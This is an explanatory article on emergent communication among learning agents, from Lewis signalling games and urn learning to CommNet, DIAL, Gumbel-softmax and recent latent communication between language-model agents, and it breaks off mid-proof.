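# Emergent communication among neural agents trained by feedback, and the signal redundancy problem

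## What is a signalling convention?

Emergent communication is the study of how agents that begin without a common code come to exchange useful signals. Philosophers have studied this question with small mathematical games since the 1960s, and language evolution researchers have used simulated populations since the 1990s. Over the past decade, machine-learning researchers have built the agents from neural networks, programs that get their behaviour from training instead of from rules written by a programmer. Training needs feedback, and some critics object that certain kinds of feedback already convey what the signals were supposed to convey. This objection is called the signal redundancy problem.

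A signalling convention is an arbitrary mapping between signals and meanings that works because the agents share it. Suppose one agent, the sender, has seen something that matters to both agents, and the other, the receiver, has to act on it but cannot see it. The sender can show a red light or a green one. At first neither colour means anything, so the receiver does not know what a red light is about, and the sender does not know how the receiver will respond to it. They cannot discuss what the colours mean because they can communicate only through the lights. Freeborn (2025) notes in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* that the receiver in such models has to learn the meanings from rewards over many rounds. If the learning goes well, the two agents end up with a convention.

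### Lewis's signalling game

In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis treated language as one of many coordination problems, situations in which people want their choices to fit together and can do this in more than one good way. He modelled signalling as a game, and Skyrms (2008) describes its basic form in *Evolution of signalling systems with multiple senders and receivers*. A state of the world occurs at random. The sender observes the state and sends a signal. The receiver observes only the signal and performs an act. Each state has exactly one right act. If the receiver performs it, both agents get a payoff of 1, and otherwise both get 0.

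Lepore and Stone's *David Lewis on Convention* works through Lewis's own example, the lantern code of the American Revolution. The sexton of a Boston church knows whether British troops are coming by land or by sea, and Paul Revere, watching from a distance, has to organise the defence. One lantern for land and two for sea works, and so does the reverse, as long as both men use the same code.

The smallest version of the game has two equally likely states, two signals (a and b) and two acts. A strategy is a complete rule for what to do in every case, so the sender has four to choose from:

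| Sender's strategy | In state 1 | In state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | send a | send b |
| S2 | send b | send a |
| S3 | send a | send a |
| S4 | send b | send b |

The receiver also has four:

| Receiver's strategy | On signal a | On signal b |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | act 1 | act 2 |
| R2 | act 2 | act 1 |
| R3 | act 1 | act 1 |
| R4 | act 2 | act 2 |

That makes sixteen pairs. The expected payoff of a pair is the probability of state 1 times the payoff in state 1, plus the same product for state 2. If the sender plays S1 and the receiver R1, state 1 leads to signal a and act 1, state 2 leads to signal b and act 2, and the pair earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. The other fifteen work out the same way:

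| | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| S2 | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| S3 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| S4 | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

Only two pairs are perfect, S1 with R1 and S2 with R2. Lewis called these signalling systems. They differ only in which signal goes with which state, and if one agent alone departs from either system, the payoff for both agents always falls.

A sender that plays S3 is pooling, which means it uses one signal for several meanings, so the receiver cannot tell them apart. Suppose the receiver plays R3, performing act 1 whatever signal it sees. The pair is right in state 1 and wrong in state 2, and earns ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½. This is a poor result, but it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither agent can improve it by changing strategy alone. The signal never varies, so the receiver would learn nothing by attending to it, and the receiver would ignore any other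 signal the sender tried.

Pooling can also produce a high success rate when one state is much more common than the others. If state 2 occurs nine times in ten, a receiver that always performs act 2 is right 90 per cent of the time without any communication. A success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a receiver that ignored the signals would have scored.

With three or more states, an intermediate case called partial pooling is possible. In Skyrms's example, the sender uses one signal for state 1 and another for both states 2 and 3, and the receiver responds to the ambiguous signal with act 3. If the three states are equally likely, the pair succeeds two-thirds of the time and is again stuck, with a third signal unused.

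The number of perfect systems grows very quickly with the number of states. With N states and N signals, the first state can take any of the N signals, the second any of the remaining N − 1, and so on, which gives N! (N factorial) systems, as Shearer points out in *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence*. Three states allow 6, five allow 120, and ten allow 3,628,800. Perfect systems are still rare among the possible pairs of strategies. Each agent has N to the power N strategies, so a three-state game has 729 pairs, of which 6 are perfect, and a five-state game has 9,765,625, of which 120 are perfect.

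Nothing in the game favours one perfect system over another. Skyrms (2008) observes in *Signals* that relabelling the signals in the same way for sender and receiver leaves every payoff unchanged. In real life, some signals are more likely to be adopted because they resemble what they stand for or otherwise attract attention. Lewis's model excludes these advantages, so which system emerges depends only on what these particular agents happened to do with each other.

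How much a signal reveals is separate from whether the agents understand each other. Freeborn, following Skyrms, measures the information a signal carries about a state as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the state's probability given the signal and its probability beforehand. In a two-state signalling system, signal a raises the probability of its state from ½ to 1, so it carries log₂(1 ÷ ½) = 1 bit. Under pooling, the probability stays at ½ and the signal carries zero bits. But a sender that plays S1 also transmits a full bit to a receiver that plays R2, and that pair fails every time because the sender's usage and the receiver's response, though each perfectly regular, do not match. Whether a convention exists therefore depends on both agents and cannot be determined by inspecting the sender alone.

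The game also doesn't specify what kind of meaning a signal has. Lepore and Stone point out that a single lantern could mean that the British are coming by land or be an order to prepare the land defences. The payoffs are the same under both readings.

### Conventions that nobody agreed on

Lewis built this apparatus to answer a challenge from W. V. Quine. The first conventions of language could not have come from agreements, as conventions are usually thought to, because people would already have needed a language to agree in. Bertrand Russell had mocked the idea of speechless elders meeting to settle the word for a cow, and Quine asked, "What is convention when there can be no thought of convening?" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*, 2007). Lewis replied that people can coordinate without talking. When they first face a coordination problem, they do whatever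 occurs to them, and sometimes their choices fit. A success sets a precedent, which gives everyone a reason to expect the same again, and acting on that expectation strengthens it. Lewis gave an example from his home town of Oberlin, Ohio, where the telephone service used to cut off local calls after three minutes. Residents soon fell into a practice in which the original caller rang back and the other party waited, though some other rule would have worked nearly as well.

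Lewis's first definition of a convention does not mention agreement. A regularity in how people behave in a recurring situation is a convention if everyone conforms to it, expects the others to conform, and prefers to conform on condition that the others do, because the situation is a coordination problem and the regularity solves it. His later version adds that there must be an alternative regularity that would also have solved the problem, and that all of this is common knowledge, meaning roughly that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. *Convention for One* (2026) describes Lewis's account and the work that followed it as still arguably the received view in philosophy.

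It is far from obvious that a neural network expects or prefers anything, so it is unclear how much of this definition can apply to one. Its more demanding clauses are disputed even for humans. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined an isolated people who believe that theirs is the only possible language, and argued that their words are still conventional. Planer and Godfrey-Smith, in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, recount how Skyrms dropped both common knowledge and rational choice and showed that natural selection can produce Lewis's signalling systems in organisms with little or no mental life. Trial-and-error learning can also produce them. The idea that carries over to artificial agents is the weaker one of an arbitrary mapping that is useful because the agents share it.

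### Two neural networks and a signal

According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), a game theorist takes the set of messages as given and asks which ways of using them are equilibria, while a machine-learning researcher studying the same game treats the channel as another trainable component and asks whether the agents will learn to use it. In machine-learning terms, total pooling is a channel that the agents ignore.

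Neural experiments often use the referential game, in which the receiver has to pick out the object that the sender was shown. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which two agents look at the same scene, which may consist of three colours or several photographs. One object is the topic, which the sender has to convey. The sender utters a single symbol and the receiver points at an object.

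A neural network is a mathematical function that turns one list of numbers into another. Its many adjustable numbers, called weights, determine which output each input produces. In a signalling experiment, the sender's network turns the scene into a probability for each available signal, and the receiver's network turns the signal into a probability for each object. The sender in Toquebiau and colleagues' model scores a symbol by how well it fits the topic minus, roughly, how well it fits the closest rival in the scene, so a symbol that fits everything in the scene gets a low score. The weights start out random, and the symbols are also arbitrary at first.

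Training a network requires a loss, a number that measures how bad an output was. A common loss for the receiver is −log p, where p is the probability that the receiver gave to the true topic. With natural logarithms, the loss is 2.30 if p was 0.1, 0.69 if p was 0.5, and 0.11 if p was 0.9. The loss falls as the receiver learns to link the sender's signal with the right topic.

The gradient gives, for each weight, how much the loss would change if that weight increased slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on the next example, often millions of times. Each step makes the receiver slightly more likely to interpret that signal correctly next time.

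Backpropagation is the standard procedure for computing the gradient. It starts at the loss and works backwards through the network one layer at a time, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. If the sender's network produces the signal as a list of numbers, the calculation can continue past the receiver's input, through the signal and into the sender's weights, as if the two agents were a single network with a narrow middle.

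Reinforcement learning does not need that connection. The learner tries an action, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat actions that led to high rewards. The sender's action is its choice of signal, and its reward depends on the receiver's response. In the simple scheme that Freeborn describes, the sender keeps a tally for each signal in each state, starting at one, and picks signals in proportion to their tallies. If signal a happens to succeed in state 1, its tally there rises to two, and the sender will choose it in that state with probability 2/3 instead of ½. This success starts to move the pair towards one of the two systems, although learners of this type do not always reach a perfect system in larger games.

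Which of these methods will work depends partly on whether the signal is discrete or continuous. A discrete signal is a choice from a fixed list, like a word or a lantern pattern. Programmers usually write it as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in the place of the chosen symbol and 0 everywhere else. A continuous signal is a list of numbers that can take any value in a range. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes systems in which agents pass each other continuous vectors and backpropagation tunes the whole system from end to end. Backpropagation is easy to use here because a small change in the sender's weights makes a small change in the vector. With a discrete signal, a small change in the weights usually leaves the chosen symbol the same and occasionally switches it to a different one, so there is no useful slope to follow.

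Continuous signals are at least as arbitrary as discrete ones. If the sender rotated all its vectors by some angle and the receiver rotated them back, the payoffs would be the same. There are therefore infinitely many equally good systems, compared with N! in the discrete game.

### Three forms of feedback

After a round is over, different experiments let the agents find out very different things about it. Three forms of feedback cover most of the ground:

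- Success feedback is information only on whether the interaction succeeded. Example: both agents receive 1 if the receiver pointed at the right object and 0 if it did not.
- Corrective feedback identifies the topic to the receiver after a failure. Example: the receiver points at the blue square, and the sender then points at the red one.
- Backpropagated feedback consists of error derivatives that pass from the receiver's network through the signal into the sender's. Example: the sender's weights shift in whatever direction would have lowered the receiver's loss.

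Spike, Stadler and colleagues (2016), in *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling*, distinguish reward from pointing by what the receiver learns after a failure. From a missing reward, it learns only that its guess was wrong, whereas pointing shows it which object was the topic. The difference depends on the number of candidates. With ten objects in view, a missing reward leaves nine possibilities, but with two it leaves only one, so in Lewis's smallest game a reward of 0 identifies the state as reliably as pointing would.

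Experiments can combine these forms or rely on one. Toquebiau and colleagues give both agents a reward of 1 or 0 and tell the receiver the topic when a round fails. The sender's loss is multiplied by the reward, so it learns only from successful rounds, while the receiver learns from every round. Neither agent has access to the other's internal workings. By contrast, *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* (2025) uses a discrete referential game in which backpropagation trains sender and receiver together, with a Gumbel-Softmax layer where the sender produces its symbols.

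## How do agents learn to communicate from backpropagated errors?

Two systems from 2016, CommNet and DIAL, showed that agents can learn a useful code when backpropagation carries the receiver's error through the signal into the sender's network. Earlier multi-agent systems relied on message structures that people had fixed in advance (Wittner, 2026, *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*).

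### CommNet

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) gives robot football as an example of hand-designed communication, where programmers had the players broadcast their position and distance from the ball. In the paper's own model, CommNet, the programmer supplies only a channel, and training determines what the agents transmit on it. CommNet is for fully cooperative teams, in which every agent gets the same reward regardless of its contribution.

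Suppose there are J agents, and agent j has a partial view of the situation, s_j. A decision then goes through these steps:

1. An encoder network r turns each agent's view into a list of numbers, the agent's hidden state: h_j^0 = r(s_j). The incoming message c_j^0 is usually zero at this point.
2. A network f combines the hidden state with the incoming message to make a new hidden state: h_j^(i+1) = f^i(h_j^i, c_j^i).
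3. Each agent receives a new message, the mean of the other agents' hidden states: c_j^(i+1) = (1/(J − 1)) × Σ h_j'^(i+1), where the sum runs over every agent j' except j.
4. After K rounds of steps 2 and 3 (two rounds in many of the experiments), a decoder network q turns the final hidden state into a probability for each action, and the agent draws its action from these probabilities.

Every agent both sends and receives messages. If three agents have the hidden states (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the first receives (0.5, 1), the mean of the other two. This mean doesn't show which agent contributed what, unless the hidden states encode that. Dividing by J − 1, the number of other agents, keeps the messages at about the same scale when agents join or leave.

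All the agents use the same r, f and q, which is called parameter sharing. They behave differently only because they receive different inputs. With parameter sharing, the team can change size without retraining, and the order of the agents doesn't matter. It also guarantees that all the agents use the same code, since the same weights produce and interpret it.

In the simplest version, f is a single layer, h_j^(i+1) = σ(H h_j^i + C c_j^i). H holds the weights on an agent's own state, C holds the weights on the incoming message, and σ is a fixed nonlinear function. If we write the hidden states of three agents one after another as a single long vector, one round of communication is just one layer of an ordinary network, with these blocks of weights:

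| | From agent 1 | From agent 2 | From agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To agent 1 | H | C/2 | C/2 |
| To agent 2 | C/2 | H | C/2 |
| To agent 3 | C/2 | C/2 | H |

Sukhbaatar and colleagues write that when agents cooperate fully, it makes no difference whether each has its own controller or all of them are parts of one larger model. During training, then, the "communication" consists of the off-diagonal connections in one big network. The agents become separate only after training, when each can run its own copy of the weights on its own view and receive only messages from outside.

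### Training with answers and training with reward

CommNet can learn in two ways. One is supervised training, in which someone supplies the right action for each agent and the loss is the −log p described earlier. Backpropagation carries the error from each agent's decoder back through its hidden states, through the mean, and into the computations of the agents whose states were averaged.

When nobody knows the right actions, training adds reinforcement learning to backpropagation. The agents sample actions and collect a reward. The update then makes each sampled action more likely if the reward was higher than a baseline, and less likely if it was lower. The baseline is a prediction of the reward, which the network also learns to make. The error still passes backwards through the messages, but it now comes from the sampled actions and their reward.

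Sukhbaatar and colleagues tried both methods on a simple game. The program draws five agents at random from a pool of 500, and they each pull one of five levers at the same time. The reward is proportional to the number of different levers pulled. Each agent is given only its own identity number. For the supervised version, the researchers sorted the five numbers and trained each agent to pull the lever matching its rank.

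| Share of the five levers pulled | Supervised | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Independent agents | 0.59 | 0.59 |

The independent agents had the same network with the messages set to zero, and their score of 0.59 is oddly low. If each of the five agents pulled one of the five levers at random, the probability that nobody pulled a particular lever would be 0.8^5 ≈ 0.33, so the team would pull 0.67 of the levers on average. Agents that cannot communicate do best when, across the pool, they pull all the levers equally often. A score of 0.59 therefore means that these agents favoured some levers over others. For comparison, spreading the pulls evenly over only four levers would give 0.61. The gain from communication is better measured from 0.67 than from 0.59, but it is still large.

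A mean is enough here, even though it blends four messages into one. If each hidden state had an entry for every identity number, equal to 1 if the agent's own number was lower and 0 if not, then entry 212 of the mean would be the fraction of the other agents with numbers below 212. If agent 212 found 0.5 there, two of the other four agents would have lower numbers, so it should pull the third lever. CommNet's hidden states had only 128 entries, so the trained agents needed a more compact encoding, though the states did appear smoothly ordered by identity number when plotted.

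The traffic junction task is harder. Up to ten cars at a time cross a four-way junction on a 14 × 14 grid, each on one of three routes, and at every step a car either advances one cell or brakes. Each car sees only the cells around it but can exchange messages with every other car. A collision carries a 10-point penalty, and a small penalty that grows with each car's time on the road discourages waiting. A run of 40 steps fails if it includes any collision. The hard version has four connected junctions and up to twenty cars.

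The failure rates below are averages over five training runs. The MLP module is a plain network with no memory between time steps, while the RNN module carries its hidden state from one step to the next.

| Version and module | CommNet | Discrete signals | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, MLP | 2.2% | 15.8% | 20.6% |
| Standard, RNN | 7.6% | 15.2% | 19.5% |
| Hard, RNN | 22.5% | 28.2% | 26.9% |

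CommNet had a clear advantage in the standard version with either module. In the hard version, it beat the independent agents by 4.4 percentage points, but the standard deviation across runs was about 6 points for both, so this is weak evidence of a benefit. Agents using discrete signals did no better in the hard version than agents that didn't communicate.

The comparison with discrete signals also changes both the channel and the feedback. Sampling a symbol breaks the chain of derivatives, so Sukhbaatar and colleagues had to train the choice of symbols by reward. The gap between 2.2 and 15.8 per cent could come from the richer channel, the richer feedback, or both.

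The cars' dependence on messages is clearer when they cannot see each other. Singh, Jain and Sukhbaatar (2018), in *Learning when to Communicate at Scale in Multiagent Cooperative and Competitive Tasks*, retested CommNet with cars that could observe only their own location. On a medium-difficulty junction, CommNet succeeded 54.3 per cent of the time, compared with 3.4 per cent for agents without communication. The original CommNet paper had reported about 90 per cent success with zero visibility, so the success rate seems to depend a good deal on the set-up.

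### The gradient that reaches the sender

A small case shows what passes back through the signal. Let the receiver multiply the signal c by a matrix of weights W to get a score for each possible answer, z = Wc. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Write the right answer t as a one-hot vector y. The loss is

L = −log p_t = −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

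Now differentiate with respect to one score, z_k. The second term gives exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j), which is p_k. The first gives −1 if k is the right answer and 0 otherwise. Together they give dL/dz = p − y. Since z = Wc, the chain rule then gives

dL/dc = Wᵀ(p − y)

The factor p − y is the receiver's error. Its only negative entry is the one for the right answer, and the positive entries show how much probability the receiver wasted on each wrong one. The factor Wᵀ translates this error into the terms of the signal: it depends on how the receiver currently responds to each number in c. The sender's network gets the product, which is the direction in which the signal should have been different for this particular receiver to do better on this particular topic. (How much this gives away matters for the signal redundancy problem.)

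For example, suppose the signal has two numbers, the receiver has three possible answers, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). The signal starts at (0, 0), so every answer has probability 1/3. If the second answer is right, then p − y = (1/3, −2/3, 1/3), and multiplying by Wᵀ gives the gradient for the signal, (0, −1). Training moves the signal against this gradient, so a step of size 1 would change it to (0, 1). The scores would then be 0, 1 and −1, and the probability of the right answer would rise from 0.33 to 0.67.

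Backpropagation continues into the sender's weights and changes those, rather than the signal directly, so that the same topic will produce a signal nearer to (0, 1) next time. In CommNet, each receiver takes the mean of the signals from the other J − 1 agents, so the gradient it passes back to each sender is divided by J − 1. The gradients a sender gets from all its receivers are then added together.

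With reward in place of answers, y drops out. The receiver samples an action a, which we can write as a one-hot vector e_a, and gets a reward R. With a baseline b, the gradient becomes

dL/dc = (R − b) Wᵀ(p − e_a)

So the sampled action takes the place of the right answer, and a single number sets the size and sign of the update. Suppose that, in the same example, the receiver tries answer 1 and gets 0, with a baseline of 1/3. The gradient is (1/3, 0), and a step of size 1 moves the signal to (−1/3, 0). Answer 1 becomes less likely, as it should, but most of the probability it loses goes to answer 3, and the probability of the right answer falls from 0.33 to 0.32.

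These errors cancel over many trials. If the reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for anything else, averaging over all the actions the receiver might sample gives p_t × Wᵀ(p − y). This is the supervised gradient multiplied by p_t, the probability that the receiver already assigns to the right answer. In the example it is a third as large, and with a thousand equally likely candidates it would be a thousandth as large, with a lot of added noise. Training on reward therefore moves the sender in the same direction on average as supervised training, but usually takes far more trials.

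### DIAL: continuous in training, discrete in use

CommNet's agents still exchange long lists of precise numbers after training, which is more than many real channels can carry. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, addressed this with differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), in which agents use one kind of channel during training and another afterward.

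Learning to communicate from backpropagated errors relies on centralised training with decentralised execution. During training, one algorithm has access to all the agents and can pass anything between them, including gradients. After training, each agent has only its own observations and the messages it receives through a narrow channel. This suits, for example, a group of robots that engineers train together in a simulator and then send out separately.

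A DIAL agent's network outputs a set of Q-values and a message. Each Q-value estimates the total reward that will follow if the agent takes a certain action now. The message is a real number m, or several numbers if the channel has room for several bits. During training, the program adds random noise to m and maps the result into the range from 0 to 1 with the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The receiver's network takes this value as an ordinary input. After training, the receiver instead gets a 1 if m is above zero and a 0 otherwise.

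Rewards are the only outside feedback here, since nobody tells the agents the right actions. The loss is the squared difference between a Q-value and a target, which is the reward just received plus the highest Q-value estimated for the next step. The gradient that reaches the sender is the error in the receiver's Q-value multiplied by how steeply that Q-value changes with the message, so it has the same two parts as Wᵀ(p − y). If the message also influenced later messages, backpropagation adds their effects on later errors.

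The noise pushes the agents to learn messages that will still work when converted to bits. Foerster and colleagues mostly used noise with a standard deviation of 2. A sender that outputs m = 0 produces 0.5 without noise, but a typical disturbance of 2 in either direction moves it to 0.12 or 0.88, so the receiver cannot rely on it. With m = 6, the same disturbances give nearly identical values, 0.982 and 0.9997. Only messages far from zero in either direction get through reliably. The researchers calculated that noise above about this level leaves room for two distinguishable messages, or one bit. Without noise, the messages in one of their tasks stayed bunched around the centre, where a threshold at zero would separate them poorly.

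That task was a version of a well-known riddle. Every day a warden picks one prisoner at random and takes them to a room with a light switch. The prisoner can set the switch either way, and can also announce that every prisoner has now been in the room. The team gets a reward of 1 if the announcement is true and −1 if it's false. The prisoners can communicate only through the switch, which holds one bit. Even with four prisoners and ten days, Foerster and colleagues counted 4 to the power 354,288 possible combinations of strategies.

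The comparison method was RIAL, in which agents learn their messages from reward without passing gradients to each other. With three prisoners, both methods found an optimal strategy within 5,000 episodes, though DIAL with shared parameters found one much sooner. In DIAL's strategy, the switch recorded whether one or two prisoners had visited so far. With four prisoners, DIAL with shared parameters did best, and RIAL without shared parameters did no better than agents that could not communicate. DIAL without shared parameters did about as well as RIAL with them, so on this task sharing parameters helped about as much as passing gradients between agents.

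The gradient mattered more in two games with images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. In the first, each agent sees a red or green digit and can send one bit to the other. The reward depends on the digit's colour and, more heavily, on whether it is odd or even. In the second, the agents exchange one bit per step, and at the fifth step each must name the other's digit. The fifth bit arrives too late to use, but the first four are just enough to distinguish ten digits. DIAL did far better than RIAL in both games and reached the best possible performance in the second. RIAL shifted between poor solutions in the first game and learned nothing in the second.

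The preprint of the same paper explains the difference with a simpler game. The sender sees a random bit and sends one bit, and the receiver sees a second random bit and picks action 0 or 1. The reward is 1 if the two observed bits and the action add up to an even number, and −1 otherwise. Before the agents share a code, the average reward for either message is zero, whatever the sender saw, so a sender that learns only from reward has no reason to prefer one. In DIAL, the reward is multiplied by the slope of the receiver's estimate of the reward with respect to the message, and this slope depends on what the receiver saw and did. When the reward is 1, the gradient moves the message in the direction that raises the estimate, and when it is −1, the gradient moves the message in the direction that lowers it. Once the estimate responds even slightly to the message, and in opposite directions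 for successes and failures, the two kinds of outcome push the message the same way.

### Discrete symbols with Gumbel-softmax

DIAL still has a mismatch between training and use, because the receiver trains on noisy values between 0 and 1 but later receives bits. The simplest remedy is the straight-through estimator, which *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning* (2023) compares with other methods for DIAL-style messages. The sender transmits bits from the start of training, and backpropagation passes the gradient through the threshold unchanged.

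For a choice among many symbols, researchers mostly use the Gumbel-softmax trick. Say the sender's network gives the symbols probabilities p_1 to p_K. The program draws a random number u_k between 0 and 1 for each symbol and computes g_k = −log(−log u_k). If it then picks the symbol with the highest log p_k + g_k, each symbol comes up with exactly its intended probability. This puts all the randomness into the g_k, which don't depend on the sender's weights. The only remaining obstacle is picking the highest, and a softmax with a temperature τ can stand in for that:

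w_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

If three symbols have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the random draws are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.5, the second symbol is chosen. At τ = 1 the formula gives (0.20, 0.66, 0.14), a blurred version of that choice. At τ = 0.2 it gives (0.003, 0.997, 0.0005), which is almost one-hot. A low temperature approximates a real choice more closely, but the slope nearly vanishes, so the sender learns slowly.

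*Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (Havrylov and Titov, 2017) used this method in a referential game with photographs. The receiver had to find the topic among 128 images, and the sender, which saw only the topic, could send up to 14 symbols from a vocabulary of 10,000. When agents trained with blurred vectors switched to real symbols, success fell by as much as 20 per cent. A blurred vector can carry much more information than a symbol, and the receiver had come to depend on that extra information.

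Havrylov and Titov therefore combined the two tricks, following *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016). The receiver gets the actual symbol in the forward pass, (0, 1, 0) in the example, but the backward pass computes the gradient as if it had received (0.20, 0.66, 0.14). This mismatch biases the gradient. To check how much the bias matters, they estimated the angle between this gradient and the true one. After 400 updates, the angle was below 90 degrees more than 99 per cent of the time, so a small enough step would almost always reduce the loss.

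Havrylov and Titov compared this with REINFORCE, a standard method of learning from reward. REINFORCE usually needed about five times as many updates and led to less successful codes, except when messages were only one symbol long, in which case it did better. They guess that short messages make the noise in REINFORCE tolerable, so its lack of bias matters more. This exception is important because Lewis's game and many of its descendants use single symbols.

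Gumbel-softmax has since become the usual choice for discrete signals. *Emergent Quantized Communication* (2022) attributes this to its ease of use but lists two drawbacks. One-hot vectors limit how much information a symbol can carry, and sampling makes training less accurate and requires more computation.

### What newer systems keep and change

Most later architectures keep the differentiable channel and change something around it. One obvious thing to change was the plain mean, which gives an irrelevant message as much weight as a crucial one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the now-common form, in which agent i updates its state to σ(W h_i + Σ_j α_ij W_m h_j). The attention weight α_ij determines how much agent j's message counts in agent i's update, and training adjusts how the network computes it. If every α_ij is 1/(J − 1), the update is the same as CommNet's.

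Singh and colleagues point out that treating the team as one big network requires a single shared loss, which rules out agents with different interests. Their system, IC3Net, keeps CommNet's mean but gives each agent its own reward and a gate that can block its messages. On the medium junction with blind cars, IC3Net succeeded 89.3 per cent of the time and CommNet 54.3 per cent. They fixed the gate open for this test, so the improvement came from the individual rewards. The gate is a yes-or-no choice that agents learn from reward, and *When to Communicate* (2026) reports that it makes communication erratic during training.

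Parameter sharing also has limits. *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination* (2026) argues that neither CommNet nor DIAL readily fits teams with different kinds of members. In *Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), agents still share the weights that process messages, and the sender gets gradients from two of the receiver's networks, the one that chooses actions and a critic that estimates future reward.

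In 2020, Benjamin Freed and colleagues introduced a way to avoid the bias of the straight-through methods. *Learning what to say and how precisely* (Kapoor, Bhisikar and colleagues, 2025) extended it from signals between 0 and 1 to signals of any size and sign. The sender and receiver share a stream of random numbers. The sender adds the current random number to its signal, rounds the sum to the centre of a grid cell and transmits the cell's position as an integer. The receiver converts the integer back to the cell's centre and subtracts the same random number. Suppose the signal is 0.6, the grid spacing 0.25 and the random number 0.1. The sum, 0.7, falls in the cell from 0.5 to 0.75, whose centre is 0.625, so the receiver recovers 0.525. In theory, this is equivalent to adding independent noise to the signal, so the derivative is exactly 1 and the gradient has no bias, even though only an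 integer crosses the channel. The method requires the agents to have synchronised random number generators.

Kapoor and colleagues also penalized the agents for longer messages. In a small navigation task, the trained sender used 0.25 bits on average for the most common destination and about 16 for the rarest. Adding the method to IC3Net and three attention-based systems reduced communication by at least a factor of ten, generally without hurting performance. With the same method, a plain Transformer, the standard network behind language models, did about as well as the systems with purpose-built communication modules. If that result holds more widely, much of the architectural work since CommNet was less important than it seemed.

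Since 2025, researchers have also applied these ideas to agents that are already language models. Such agents can pass internal vectors to each other instead of text, which *Beyond tokens* (2026) calls latent communication. In *Learning to Communicate*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) have a chain of agents pass on their key-value caches, the intermediate results that a language model stores for text it has already processed. They train the system with the same −log p loss as above. An 8-billion-parameter model scored 76.7 per cent this way on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, compared with 56.7 per cent for an untrained method of passing caches. On the 2025 competition, the scores were much closer, at 56.7 and 53.3 per cent. Their equations let gradients flow through every agent, but in their diagram of the procedure, training changes only a small set of weights in the last agent, which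 learns to interpret the cache while the earlier agents stay fixed.

*Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026) is closer to CommNet and averages incoming messages with the same formula. Its agents are diffusion language models, which write by repeatedly revising a partly blank text. The models stay frozen, and supervised training changes only a small module that writes and reads the messages. To check that the content of a message matters, the researchers swapped in messages from other questions. On science questions with the relevant facts split between two agents, the receiver got 72.6 per cent right with no message, 80.8 per cent with the right message and 46.8 per cent with the wrong one. If the receiver had only benefited from extra input, the wrong message would not have lowered its score so much. The researchers note that they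 have not demonstrated an emergent language.

Agents can even communicate without this training. In *J-Comm* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one frozen language model sends another a mixture of weights over their shared vocabulary, and the receiver rebuilds a vector from its own representations of the same words. No gradient passes between the models, and they don't need to form a convention because the vocabulary already gives them one.

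## How do agents learn to communicate from reward alone?

Two agents can develop a perfect code even if their only feedback is whether each round succeeded, but they are certain to do so only in very small games. In larger games they often get stuck with an ambiguous code, and neural agents often never start communicating. Researchers have found several changes to the learning rule that make both failures less common.

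### Learning with urns

The simplest learner is the Roth-Erev or urn model, which uses balls in urns to represent the tallies that Freeborn describes. The sender has an urn for each state, holding balls labelled with signals. The receiver has an urn for each signal, holding balls labelled with acts. Every urn starts with one ball of each kind. In each round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends that signal, and the receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs that act. Both then put their balls back, and each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn only if the act was right.

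Here are four possible rounds of the game with two equally likely states:

| Round | State | Signal | Act | Sender's urn for state 1 | Sender's urn for state 2 | Chance of success next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | | 1 a, 1 b | 1 a, 1 b | 0.500 |
| 1 | 2 | a | 2 | 1 a, 1 b | 2 a, 1 b | 0.514 |
| 2 | 1 | a | 2 | 1 a, 1 b | 2 a, 1 b | 0.514 |
| 3 | 1 | b | 1 | 1 a, 2 b | 2 a, 1 b | 0.556 |
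| 4 | 2 | a | 2 | 1 a, 2 b | 3 a, 1 b | 0.587 |

The success in round 1 makes state 1 harder to communicate, because signal a now leads to act 2 two times in three. But it also breaks the tie between the signals, so a lucky success in one state favours the other signal in the other state. In state 1, signal a now succeeds one time in three and signal b one time in two, so the next ball added to the urn for state 1 has a 60 per cent chance of being a b.

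### Why the two-state game always works

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009) proved in *Learning to signal* that urn learners in this game converge to a perfect code with probability 1.

1. Both agents add a ball after the same rounds, so the receiver's urns always mirror the sender's. Four numbers therefore describe the whole process: the shares of the sender's balls that are a or b in the urn for state 1 or state 2. Call them x_1a, x_1b, x_2a and x_2b.
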